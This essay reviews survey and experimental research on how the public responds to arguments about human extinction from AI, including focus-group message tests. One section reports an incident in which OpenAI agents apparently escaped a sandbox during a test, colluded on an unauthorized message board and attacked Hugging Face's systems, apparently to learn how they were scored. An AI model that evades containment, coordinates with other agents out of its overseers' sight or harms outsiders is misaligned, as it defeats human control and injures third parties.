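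The British trial compared harms, so it doesn't show whether consent, fairness or expected-value arguments work best. A single score for extinction would hide the difference if, for example, a consent message about extinction would have scored 30 and an expected-value message 5, or the reverse.

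## Experiments on probabilities, extinction and future generations

Bostrom's expected-value argument for preventing extinction assumes that a catastrophe that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills nearly everyone, that future lives count heavily, and that a small chance of a vast loss deserves priority. A simpler calculation that counts only people alive now, such as a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people, needs only the last assumption. Psychologists have tested all three, mostly by asking about extinction in general rather than extinction from AI. Many people agree that extinction is uniquely terrible, or that distant generations matter, once prompted to think about it. It is harder to get them to act on expected-value calculations. In one experiment, people who had just practised these calculations gave extinction no more priority than people who hadn't.

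### Killing everyone or nearly everyone

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted the thought experiment by Derek Parfit that Bostrom borrows. They asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst:

- A: no catastrophe.
- B: a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- C: a catastrophe that immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

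The researchers lowered Parfit's 99% to 80% to make it more plausible that humanity could recover, and replaced his war with an unspecified catastrophe. Most people ranked A best and C worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference in badness was greater between A and B or between B and C.

If only the deaths matter, the difference between A and B is four times the difference between B and C, because 80% of humanity dies in B and only the other 20% is added in C. But if humanity would recover from B and go on to have the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's calculation, the difference between B and C is more than a million times the difference between A and B, because only C prevents those lives. Schubert and colleagues count a person as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they think the difference between B and C is greater.

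Only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans thought so. But in a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad, and participants rated how strongly it needs to be prevented at an average of 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Most people seem to object to extinction for the same reason they would object to any disaster that kills billions.

### What a reminder about the future does

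The British experiment had 1,251 participants and the American one had 855. In both, the researchers randomly assigned people to the plain question above or to one of four variations. In the zebra version, the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras. In the sterility version, it leaves people unable to have children but doesn't kill them. The reminder version adds a short paragraph that asks people to consider the long-term consequences and explains that humanity could recover from B and have a long future, but could not recover from C. In the utopia version, survivors and their descendants live for a very long time in a world "better than today in every conceivable way", without wars, crime or depression.

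| Version | Britons who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% |

These shares leave out anyone who didn't rank A best and C worst. Including them lowers the British figures to 19% for the plain version, 39% for the reminder and 67% for utopia, but the pattern is the same. All the differences from the plain version are statistically significant except the sterility result in the American sample.

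The zebra and sterility versions suggest that sympathy for the victims keeps people's attention on the deaths, so few think about the people who would have lived later. The reminder version is more useful to a message writer, because a few sentences roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. A message that says only that "everyone would die" and gives a number leaves most readers thinking about the deaths. If the argument depends on future generations, the writer has to point out that humanity can recover from other catastrophes but not from extinction.

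About half of the Britons and 61% of the Americans were still unpersuaded after the reminder. The utopia version persuaded many more, but campaigners can't stipulate a utopia as the experimenters did. In the survey of 183 Americans, people expected the future to be only about as good as the present. Campaigners who argue that it will be better will also be repeating the AI companies' best argument for going ahead, since those companies promise a world without disease or drudgery.

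Besides describing a better future, the utopia version guaranteed that humanity would recover from B, while the reminder said only that it could. It also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Either change might account for part of the extra 27 or so points. A writer reluctant to promise paradise could try the line about knowledge and culture by itself, though the experiment doesn't show how well it would work.

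Schubert and colleagues also put the plain question to people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking, 24 (86%) found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 37% of students at the University of Oxford. The gap is large, though the sample is very small. People who work on extinction risk find it obvious that extinction is uniquely bad, so they are poor judges of whether a message can leave that premise out.

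I think most campaigners would say this matters less for a message about AI than it may seem, because they rarely ask anyone to choose between preventing extinction and preventing the death of 80% of humanity.

Someone who thinks the death of 80% is almost as bad as extinction still has good reason to oppose a technology that might cause either. Whether extinction is much worse matters when AI competes for attention with dangers that would leave survivors, such as most pandemics and nuclear wars. The experiment measured only judgments of badness, so it doesn't show whether the reminder would make anyone more concerned or more willing to support a pause.

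### Caring about people who don't exist yet

Law and Syropoulos (2026) report in a research brief that most Americans across political affiliations say they care about people living centuries from now, though people rarely voice this concern in conversation or politics. But someone can care about future people without sharing the assumption in Bostrom's calculation that every life that never begins is a loss. Schubert and colleagues asked their 183 American participants whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint.

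People may value the continuation of humanity more than the number of lives it contains. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues describe a study in which participants preferred a long future with few people at a time, such as 1 million people for 300,000 years, to a shorter and more populous one. If that preference is common, the message "the human story would end" might move people more than "10¹⁶ lives would be lost", although a strict expected-value message needs the number.

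### The word "longtermism"

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. In November 2024 Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies of how people react to that word and to the names of related causes. In the second study, about 2,100 American adults in three groups rated terms, short descriptions, or both, on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal". Longtermism did poorly in all three groups. People also chose it most often as the item they liked least. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well in all three groups.

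About 1,200 British adults gave similar answers in the third study, in which everyone saw names with descriptions. These are some of the averages on the seven-point scale:

- AI safety: 6.00
- Global catastrophic risk reduction: 5.95
- Effective giving: 5.65
- Longtermism: 4.75

Rethink Priorities estimates that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism. Between AI safety and global catastrophic risk reduction, the split would be about 51 to 49. Longtermism's average score of 4.75 is still on the "like" side of the midpoint, so the average Briton was mildly favorable to it but liked everything else more. Each person rated several items, so the scores partly reflect comparisons between them, and someone asked about longtermism alone might rate it differently.

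None of this shows that people reject arguments about future generations. The description of longtermism referred abstractly to effects "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", while the description of global catastrophic risk reduction listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology. Participants may have preferred the second description because it was more concrete, because its dangers seemed nearer, or because it described a field of work rather than something that sounds like an ideology. Rethink Priorities warns against concluding that longtermist messages would do worse than messages about catastrophic risk.

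An earlier test gives some support to that warning. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Long termism vs existential risk*, Rethink Priorities found that the educated public reacted about equally well to longtermist messages and messages about existential risk. "Long-term risk" and "global catastrophic risk" were the two best-liked terms for describing risk, ahead of "existential risk". If the comment is accurate, people may dislike the word "longtermism" but have little objection to "long-term".

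The first of the 2024 pilots was more relevant to AI extinction. About 1,400 Americans rated movements that promote giving resources to various causes, and the researchers randomly assigned each person a moderate or a more controversial description of each cause. The moderate description of work on AI was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation". The controversial one mentioned threats that could lead to human extinction. People generally liked the controversial descriptions less, but the gap varied a lot by cause. There was no apparent gap for pandemics, even though the controversial description mentioned that future pandemics could threaten the destruction of humanity.

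So mentioning human extinction doesn't necessarily put people off a cause. Rethink Priorities suggests that Covid may have made a devastating pandemic easy to believe in. Comparing the AI descriptions can't isolate the effect of mentioning extinction, because they also offered different remedies. The moderate version offered research and regulation, while the controversial version offered only unspecified work to prevent threats.

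Rethink Priorities also opened prediction markets on six of the comparisons, to see whether people could guess the results. The markets got four of the six wrong, for example by overestimating how much Britons would like effective giving and effective altruism (a movement that looks for the best ways to help others). This is a reason not to rely on campaigners' or researchers' instincts about which words will work.

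### Ten minutes of longtermist argument

*Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) tested arguments instead of labels in three preregistered experiments with American participants. The treatment groups read four pages from the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* or watched the first ten minutes of a lecture he gave on the same ideas. In the first two experiments, the control groups filled in a personality questionnaire. In the third, the control group watched ten minutes of an Oxford philosophy lecture on another topic, which is a much better comparison.

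Everyone then rated their agreement with statements about the importance of the far future, from 0 to 100. The effects in this table are in standard deviations, so 0.2 is a small effect:

| Experiment | Material | Longtermist beliefs | Further outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,033 people) | Book | +0.21 | Legal reform for future people: +0.06, not significant |
| 1 | Lecture | +0.43 | Legal reform for future people: +0.30 |
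| 2 (969 people) | Book and written reflection | +0.09, not significant | Donation: +0.21 |
| 2 | Lecture | +0.21 | Donation: +0.19 |
| 3 (844 people) | Lecture | +0.23 | Effort for charity: no effect |

In the third experiment, the lecture raised average agreement by 5.3 points (approximate 95% interval 2.2 to 8.4), from 66.1 in the control group to 71.4. Philosophical argument about future generations can therefore persuade people, at least for a few minutes. The control group's average also shows that many people were sympathetic without hearing the argument.

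The effects on behavior were weaker. Participants in the second experiment decided how much of a $10 prize they would give to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that supports work to protect humanity's future, if they were the one participant randomly chosen to receive it. In the third, they could earn small donations for the same charity by picking out numbers on up to 15 tedious pages. Both groups completed about 3.4 pages, so the randomised comparison shows no gain in effort. Syropoulos and colleagues argue that the lecture still increased effort indirectly, because it strengthened longtermist beliefs and people with stronger beliefs did more pages. But people who care about the future may be more generous or conscientious in general, which would produce the same correlation.

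In the first experiment, the lecture increased support for legal reform to protect people living 1,000 or more years from now, but did not significantly increase support for protecting people living 100 years from now. Campaigners who think AI could kill everyone within decades don't need voters to think as far ahead as 1,000 years. The lecture also lasted ten minutes, far longer than most campaign messages, so the results don't show that a sentence about unborn generations would have the same effect.

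### Important, but sixth out of eight

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people on the remaining premise, that a small chance of extinction deserves priority. In each of two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66% to 70% said extinction in the next 100 years would be bad, 6% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. In the first American survey, 92% thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly.

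People gave extinction risk a lower priority when they had to rank it against other issues. In that survey of 185 Americans in July 2022, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". In March 2024, another 251 Americans ranked it alongside seven other issues. It came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes.

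Opinion was probably split around the average rank of 5.3. The standard deviation of the ranks was 2.7, compared with the 2.3 expected if people had placed extinction at random among the eight positions. Some people seem to have ranked extinction first or nearly first and many others last or nearly last, with fewer in between. A campaigner looking for activists should find this more encouraging than if everyone had ranked it sixth.

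Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. In the first American survey, the median answer was 30%, while the median estimate of the actual likelihood was 5%. In China, the figures were 40% and 15%. On an expected-value view, a 5% risk is already enormous, since it amounts to 400 million expected deaths among people alive now.

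But people may not have firm thresholds. In the first American survey, 71% said extinction would have to be more likely than they estimated for it to be the top priority. Yet 63% agreed that it should be the top priority, so at least 34% gave both of these conflicting answers. It would be rash to base a campaign on the assumption that voters will prioritize extinction only once the risk reaches 30%.

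### Teaching people to multiply

If people's thresholds are high because they haven't thought about the stakes, a comparison with a smaller disaster might lower them. In an experiment, Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely the death of everyone in the world would have to be to make preventing it the top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a city of one million.

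The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so by strict multiplication, someone who would act on a 10% risk to the city should act on a 10% / 8,000 = 0.00125% risk to the world. Thinking about the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction only from 20% to 9.5%. It had no detectable effect on how people prioritised preventing extinction against healthcare, education and three other issues. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour preventing extinction, the averages were 0.64 with the city question and 0.54 without it. The approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.08 to 0.28, so a small effect is possible.

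Another experiment, with 568 Americans, tested expected-value reasoning more directly. About half completed 10 to 15 minutes of training in which they estimated an event's probability and consequences, then multiplied the two. One example was a volcanic eruption that was unlikely but could kill thousands, which was enough potential harm to justify preparing for it. Of those trained, 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. The researchers then told them to apply expected-value reasoning to the questions about extinction.

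The training didn't change people's priorities. The average was −0.69 with training and −0.68 without it, and the median threshold changed little, from 22% to 20%. But the median estimate of the likelihood of extinction fell from 12% to 5%, so the trained group was further from thinking extinction likely enough to be the top priority. Perhaps the exercise made people more careful with numbers, and many gave lower estimates instead of casually writing 20% or 50%.

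That is evidence against the idea that people would put preventing extinction first if they understood the arithmetic. But unlike a campaign message, the training taught a method and left people to draw their own conclusions. It also didn't present Bostrom's case for counting future lives. An expected-value message could still work if it gave people the probability, the stakes and the conclusion.

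Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their control groups give reason to doubt this. The average was +0.54 in the city experiment and −0.68 in the training experiment, although both used American participants from the same platform and asked about the same five issues. People in the city experiment answered just after imagining a risk that would kill everyone, while those in the training experiment had first estimated how likely extinction was. The samples may have differed in other ways, but priorities could depend a good deal on what people have just been thinking about and very little on calculations.

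### One life now or ten later

Experiments on saving lives show more precisely where people's choices depart from expected-value reasoning. In *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people to choose between saving someone alive today and saving people in a future generation. The researchers raised the chance of saving the future people from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points and recorded where each participant switched. Someone who switched between 70% and 80% was assigned a switching point of 75%.

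A study of 489 people found that they discounted future lives, but not drastically. They valued a 50% chance of saving one life now about as much as a 58.4% chance of saving one life in 100 years, or a 65.5% chance of saving one in 100,000 years.

The researchers then repeated the task with 499 new participants, putting ten future lives against one present life, and the larger number made very little difference. If people had multiplied the chance by the number of lives, the required chance for lives 100 years away would have dropped to about a tenth of its earlier value, or 5.8%, but it dropped only to 51.8%. For lives 100,000 years away, it was 62.7%, almost the same as for a single life.

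These averages cover only participants with a clear switching point, who made up less than half of the sample in each study. People who always chose the present life never switched, so excluding them probably makes the averages overstate how much the whole sample favored the future. Even with that bias, the averages make it unlikely that going from 8 billion lives to 10¹⁶ would move an audience.

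Certainty mattered much more than numbers. Participants chose an action more often when it was more likely to help future people. In later experiments, Law and colleagues found that greater certainty also increased concern for future generations and support for policies to protect them. A message writer should therefore probably explain why a policy would work rather than make the stakes even larger. Bostrom's example of a policy that cuts extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point does the opposite, since people would have to value an action that will almost certainly make no difference.

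In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo asked people to choose between rescuing more people at lower odds and fewer people at higher odds, and found that preferences differed widely. A separate set of four studies found that people are very sensitive to expected numbers when an action might harm others, but depart from expected value when an action might save them. If that carries over to AI, "this company's gamble amounts to 80 million expected deaths" could work better than "this law would save 80 million lives in expectation". But the first message also comes close to accusing the company of recklessness, so any advantage might come from the accusation rather than the arithmetic.

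### Quoting an expert's number

Campaigners often state a probability by citing experts. Katja Grace and Nathan Young tried this in September 2024 in an informal poll, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. They surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven texts, and estimated the chance again. Ten were arguments that AI is dangerous, and the eleventh, a control, was about how AI might contribute a lot to music production.

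In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The argument from expert opinion, which said that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction, was the least effective at raising estimates, behind even the text about music.

An ordinary explanation is that 5% was lower than what many participants already believed. Before reading anything, they gave an average of 24% and a median of 11%. Suppose a reader moves a quarter of the way towards the experts' figure:

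- A reader who starts at 25% drops to 20%.
- A reader who starts at 11% drops to 9.5%.
- A reader who starts at 1% rises to 2%.

Because the audience's median estimate is 11%, citing a 5% risk would lead more than half of them to lower their estimates. The 5% figure could still help persuade people who think extinction is impossible, though a reader of the AI Impacts post noted that it supports "possible" and not "likely".

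The ranking is shaky, though. With 500 people and eleven texts, only about 45 read each one, and Grace and Young describe the poll as small and scrappy. People also rated the music text among the most compelling arguments that AI threatens humanity, which suggests that some weren't reading closely. Expert opinion did badly with another audience too. In the discussion of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, the list the poll grew from, one reader was surprised that expert opinion had come out as the least compelling argument. Another replied that AI experts had a terrible record of prediction and that their forecasts varied greatly with the wording of a question.

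Experts' agreement may be easier to communicate than their estimates, but hearing about it doesn't necessarily make people worry. In an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, a message about scientists' consensus on climate change made people much more accurate about what scientists think (an effect of 0.47 standard deviations). The effect on worry was 0.05, which could have been due to chance, and the message had no direct effect on support for public action. The abstract of *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports more success with consensus messages in two preregistered experiments, but they measured support for beneficial uses of AI, which is almost the opposite of what a campaigner against extinction wants.

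The choice of statistic could matter as much as the choice of expert. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. A campaigner could accurately write either that the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5% or that AI researchers put it at 16% on average. A reader who started at 11% might lower their estimate after the first message and raise it after the second.

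## Focus groups and before-and-after surveys

Campaigners who don't want to quote an expert's percentage can quote the heads of AI companies, who seem to have an incentive to play down the danger. The message-testing firm Engagious tried this in focus groups in July 2026. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the executives' warnings were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August the firm replaced the warnings with an account of a break-in by OpenAI's agents, and catastrophic risks began to seem plausible to both groups.

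### Warnings from executives, then a break-in

Engagious held the groups on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious' *We solve messaging challenges* tells prospective clients that the firm uses the dial ratings to find out why particular words worked or failed. Since 2020 Engagious has run its dial tests online, so a single group can include people from several regions.

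The firm expected that speakers would have to start with problems people already worry about, such as jobs, data centers, privacy and harm to children. Once they had earned some credibility, they could introduce catastrophic risks and finish by asking for regulation. The catastrophic risks went beyond extinction and included people using AI to cause catastrophic harm or to gain control over others, as well as AI threatening humans by itself.

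The first-round script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about these risks. Engagious doesn't explain why this failed with conservatives. They may have suspected marketing, as 26% of respondents did in the Politico poll, or disliked the three men. They may also have been harder to worry, given that YouGov found much less concern about the end of humanity among conservatives than among liberals that September. If they disliked the messengers, a campaigner could look for others, such as a general or a pastor, but new messengers might do no better if conservatives found the danger itself far-fetched.

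Between the two rounds, the full extent of the July break-in at Hugging Face became public. OpenAI's agents had carried it out during a test of their hacking skills. Engagious replaced the three executives in the script with a simple account of an OpenAI model that escaped its "sandbox" (the sealed-off computer environment meant to contain it), hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard about the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", and warnings about future dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July no longer did.

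### What else changed between the rounds

The August script differed from the July one in other ways. Engagious replaced "AI is making people dumber" with "AI is dehumanizing", which scored much better, especially with liberals. The original line had done poorly because people who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber, although they did worry about children. Dial groups are good for finding reasons like this. A randomised experiment might have shown that the original line had no effect, but it wouldn't have shown why.

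The new script also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Participants responded by bringing up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. People may be more willing to consider a claim when the speaker concedes that it sounds far-fetched, so the admission could explain part of the improvement. The Hugging Face account probably explains much of it, since participants were visibly shocked by that account, but the comparison between July and August can't show how much.

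A firm hired to produce a good script can sensibly change several weak lines at once, but a randomised experiment on the Hugging Face account would have changed only that account.

Engagious doesn't name a sponsor in its summary, and it doesn't give the number of participants or any dial ratings. The number matters more than it would in a poll, because people in a focus group hear each other. One horrified participant can set the tone for the rest. If n people sit in a group and their answers have a correlation of r with each other, the group provides about as much information as

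n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

people interviewed separately. With eight people and a correlation of 0.3, that is 8 / 3.1, or about 2.6 people. Four such groups would be worth about ten separate interviews. Dial ratings suffer less from this than remarks in the discussion do, because each person turns the dial alone.

Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" script arguing against the safety message, and knowing the sponsor would help readers judge it. Participants didn't believe its claims about rapid gains in health, food production and the economy, and they rejected the idea of AI as an endlessly patient tutor for children. That may mean the optimistic case is weak, or only that this version of it was. An AI company paying for its own script might have produced a more convincing one.

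### Danger, recklessness or both

A campaigner can use the Hugging Face incident to argue that AI is dangerous or that the company was reckless, but the incident supports these claims to different degrees.

The evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. This is strong evidence that AI agents can get around the limits their makers set, cooperate, and harm outsiders in pursuit of a trivial goal, but much weaker evidence that future agents could kill everyone.

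Suppose a listener thinks extinction would require two things: AI agents escaping control, and those agents being powerful enough to kill everyone before anybody stops them. She gives the first a 10% chance and the second, if the first happens, a 5% chance:

- Before hearing about Hugging Face, her estimate is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%.
- If the account makes her 90% sure that agents will escape control, her estimate becomes 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%.

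Her estimate has risen ninefold, though she has learned nothing about the second step. This may be proof enough for a consent message, which only requires that the danger be more than negligible. But a listener who thinks the second step has a one-in-a-million chance will still regard extinction as practically impossible, and can reasonably ask what hacking a website has to do with extinction.

The case for calling OpenAI reckless depends on what it did or failed to do. Anirudh Dinesh argues in *The Halitosis of Our Times* (Reboot Democracy, September 2026) that the incident was a chain of poor human decisions rather than a rogue AI escaping its sandbox, and that people should treat AI as engineering and stop talking about it like mythology. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. These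 complaints fit the part of the recklessness framing that concerns carelessness, but they don't establish the stronger charge that a company knowingly gambled with people's lives.

Dinesh rejects the rogue-AI story because of the human mistakes, but both can be true. A zoo that leaves a tiger's cage unlocked is careless, and the tiger is still dangerous. But emphasizing the mistakes does affect the remedy. If the only problem was a badly built sandbox, better engineering would fix it, and a listener could reasonably conclude that AI development should carry on with more care.

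It is hard to tell which argument the participants accepted. Their references to films suggest that they heard a story about a machine getting loose. But the script also included a demand for regulation "in the absence of frontier companies taking safety seriously", so they heard a complaint about the companies too. Hugging Face had never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, so a campaigner could also use the incident in a message about consent. Engagious doesn't mention testing one.

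The account may also have worked because it was a concrete story. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* attributes the slight advantage of stories about individual victims over statistics to the stories' vividness. A list of three executives' opinions isn't vivid. If vividness was the reason, an invented but realistic story might have done nearly as well, but Engagious believes listeners needed an example of actual harm.

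The audience has also changed since August. OpenAI's official report on the break-in came out on 26 August, after the last group. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that by October agents run by Anthropic and Meta had also intruded on other organisations' systems. Campaigners now have more incidents to cite, but fewer listeners will be new to them. President Trump has also rejected calls for a slowdown and complained of "negative forces" raising the subject, which gives conservatives a ready reply that the August groups didn't have.

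### Support for safeguards without fear

Engagious tested six policies:

- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
- The US would impose stronger export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would get more say over data centers.

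In the first round, participants supported these policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Someone who has never thought about extinction can still want more say over a data center because of the electricity bill, or chip controls because of China. The script had also just reminded participants of several present-day problems.

If people already support the safeguards, it is unclear why anyone would need to frighten them with the Hugging Face account. One possible reason is that none of the six policies would halt AI development, and people might need to believe in a catastrophe before they would back a pause or a ban. Fear might also make AI a higher priority for people who already agree. Both reasons are plausible, but Engagious reports no results on a pause or on how participants ranked AI against other issues.

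The discussions revealed reservations that a simple question about support would miss. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals expected companies to flout the rules or the government to enforce them incompetently. ("Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked.) Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the US restrained itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. A campaigner who heard only about their worry might have avoided the subject of international limits.

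### What happens when people read the other side

Engagious put the case for AI in a separate script. In the first round of the 2024 AI Impacts poll, Katja Grace and Nathan Young listed counterarguments directly under each argument that AI is dangerous. The results confused Grace and Young. People tended to lower their estimates of the risk, often while calling the argument fairly compelling.

Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change theirs. If people were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1 time in 80. Grace and Young removed the counterarguments in the second and fourth rounds, and estimates rose overall in those rounds. They didn't randomly assign people to see counterarguments, so other differences between the rounds could have contributed, but the counterarguments are the most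 obvious explanation.

Even without counterarguments, estimates rose by only about 1.3% on average after people read arguments for AI risk in the main round. Political opponents will supply objections, so a message that raises estimates slightly when people read it alone might not raise them at all in a real debate. A reader of the post suggested following each counterargument with a response, which might cancel out the damage done by mentioning it.

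The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human activity getting out of hand: people with very different aims gaining great power through AI, AI helping people to build catastrophic technologies, and change becoming too fast to control. Arguments about AI as a dangerous new agent, including the comparison with a second intelligent species, came next. Three arguments ranked near the bottom: that AI systems are powerful "black boxes", that anything with such large impacts might be catastrophic, and that competition among many agents could end badly.

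This order matches the Quinnipiac poll, in which more people worried about humans misusing AI than about autonomous agents. It also gives mild support to messages that blame people, although none of the top arguments was a complaint about companies. Each text had so few readers that if 20% of them raised their estimates, the margin of error is about 12 points, so only the general pattern is useful.

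Grace and Young also varied how people entered their estimates. Some typed a number, some used a slider and others pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. People who used the slider changed their answers much more often, in both directions. That probably has little to do with persuasion, because it is hard to select the same number twice with a slider. People who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates before reading anything. Young thinks the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

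So a study could appear to find a more worried or more easily persuaded public just by using a different answer box. Even the open comments didn't always clarify what had happened. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%, and explained that most people expect good things from future technology.

### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at an event that roughly followed the sequence of argument, counterargument and response that the reader of the AI Impacts post had suggested. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections such as that language models may understand human values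 better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* analyses responses from 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended. Kestin and Soares could match these 89 across identical anonymous surveys taken before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded.

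| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 50% | 70% |
| Mean estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |
| Agree that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The median rose so sharply because of the answer format. People chose among seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so the median could stay at 50% or jump to 70%, but not land in between. The mean, which rose by about 6 points, is a better guide. Most people (54 of 89) chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

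The format may also have raised the estimates. Harvard's survey offered one range below 5% and six above it. If Young is right that low options encourage low answers, leaving most of them out would encourage higher answers.

Estimates rose most among newcomers to the arguments. Of the 15 people who said they had previously heard a little about them, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. The average rise was 3 points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimates, and 2 lowered them. However, people reported their earlier familiarity only after the event, so those who had just learned a lot may have been more inclined to say they had known little.

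Kestin and Soares calculate a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favor of an upward shift. It compares how probable the result would be if each person who moved had a 29-in-35 chance of moving up with how probable it would be if up and down were equally likely:

((29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶) / (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734.

This rules out luck as a serious explanation for the rise, but it doesn't show that the arguments caused it. Without a comparison group, nobody knows how far estimates would have moved anyway. People may answer differently the second time because they have had longer to think about the question, or have just spent an hour listening to a speaker who expects AI to kill everyone. Anonymity reduces the social pressure but doesn't remove it. In the AI Impacts poll, some people raised their estimates after reading about music production. A similar audience at a lecture on another subject, like the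 control group in Syropoulos and colleagues' third experiment, would have shown how much of the 6 points to subtract.

The matched sample may also be more sympathetic than the whole audience. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because they were unconvinced, the people who stayed would make the event look more persuasive than it was.

I'd still guess that the event moved some newcomers, since a 12-point rise with nobody going down would be odd otherwise. That matters because the audience heard real objections and, unlike readers of the AI Impacts texts, replies to them. But people who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title aren't representative of the public. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them already agreed that AI extinction should be a global priority, and the event added only two people to that group.

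### Experts who had heard it before

If familiar audiences are harder to move, AI researchers should be among the hardest. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this with 111 people who had postgraduate training, published research or professional experience in AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Most were academics. They rated nine statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned passages:

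- an excerpt by Stuart Russell on the difficulty of making AI pursue what humans want
- Bill Joy's older essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning that is mostly about other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic scenario of the near future
- a magazine article about AI misuse that didn't mention extinction, as a baseline

The baseline article made this a small randomised experiment as well as a before-and-after survey. After reading, people disagreed slightly more with the statement that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" and agreed slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks. Neither change was statistically significant, and the passages had similar effects. Participants rated Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing.

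Field infers that experts hold firm worldviews and resist changing them. That may be true, but the study was too small to tell. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Answers to the statement about overstated risks had a standard deviation of about 1.2 on the five-point scale, so chance alone could separate two groups' later answers by

1.96 × 1.2 × √(1/22 + 1/22) = 0.7 points.

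Comparing each person's answers before and after would narrow this margin, perhaps by a lot. Even so, Field could easily have missed an effect as small as that of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, which raised ratings by less than 0.3 points on a scale of the same length.

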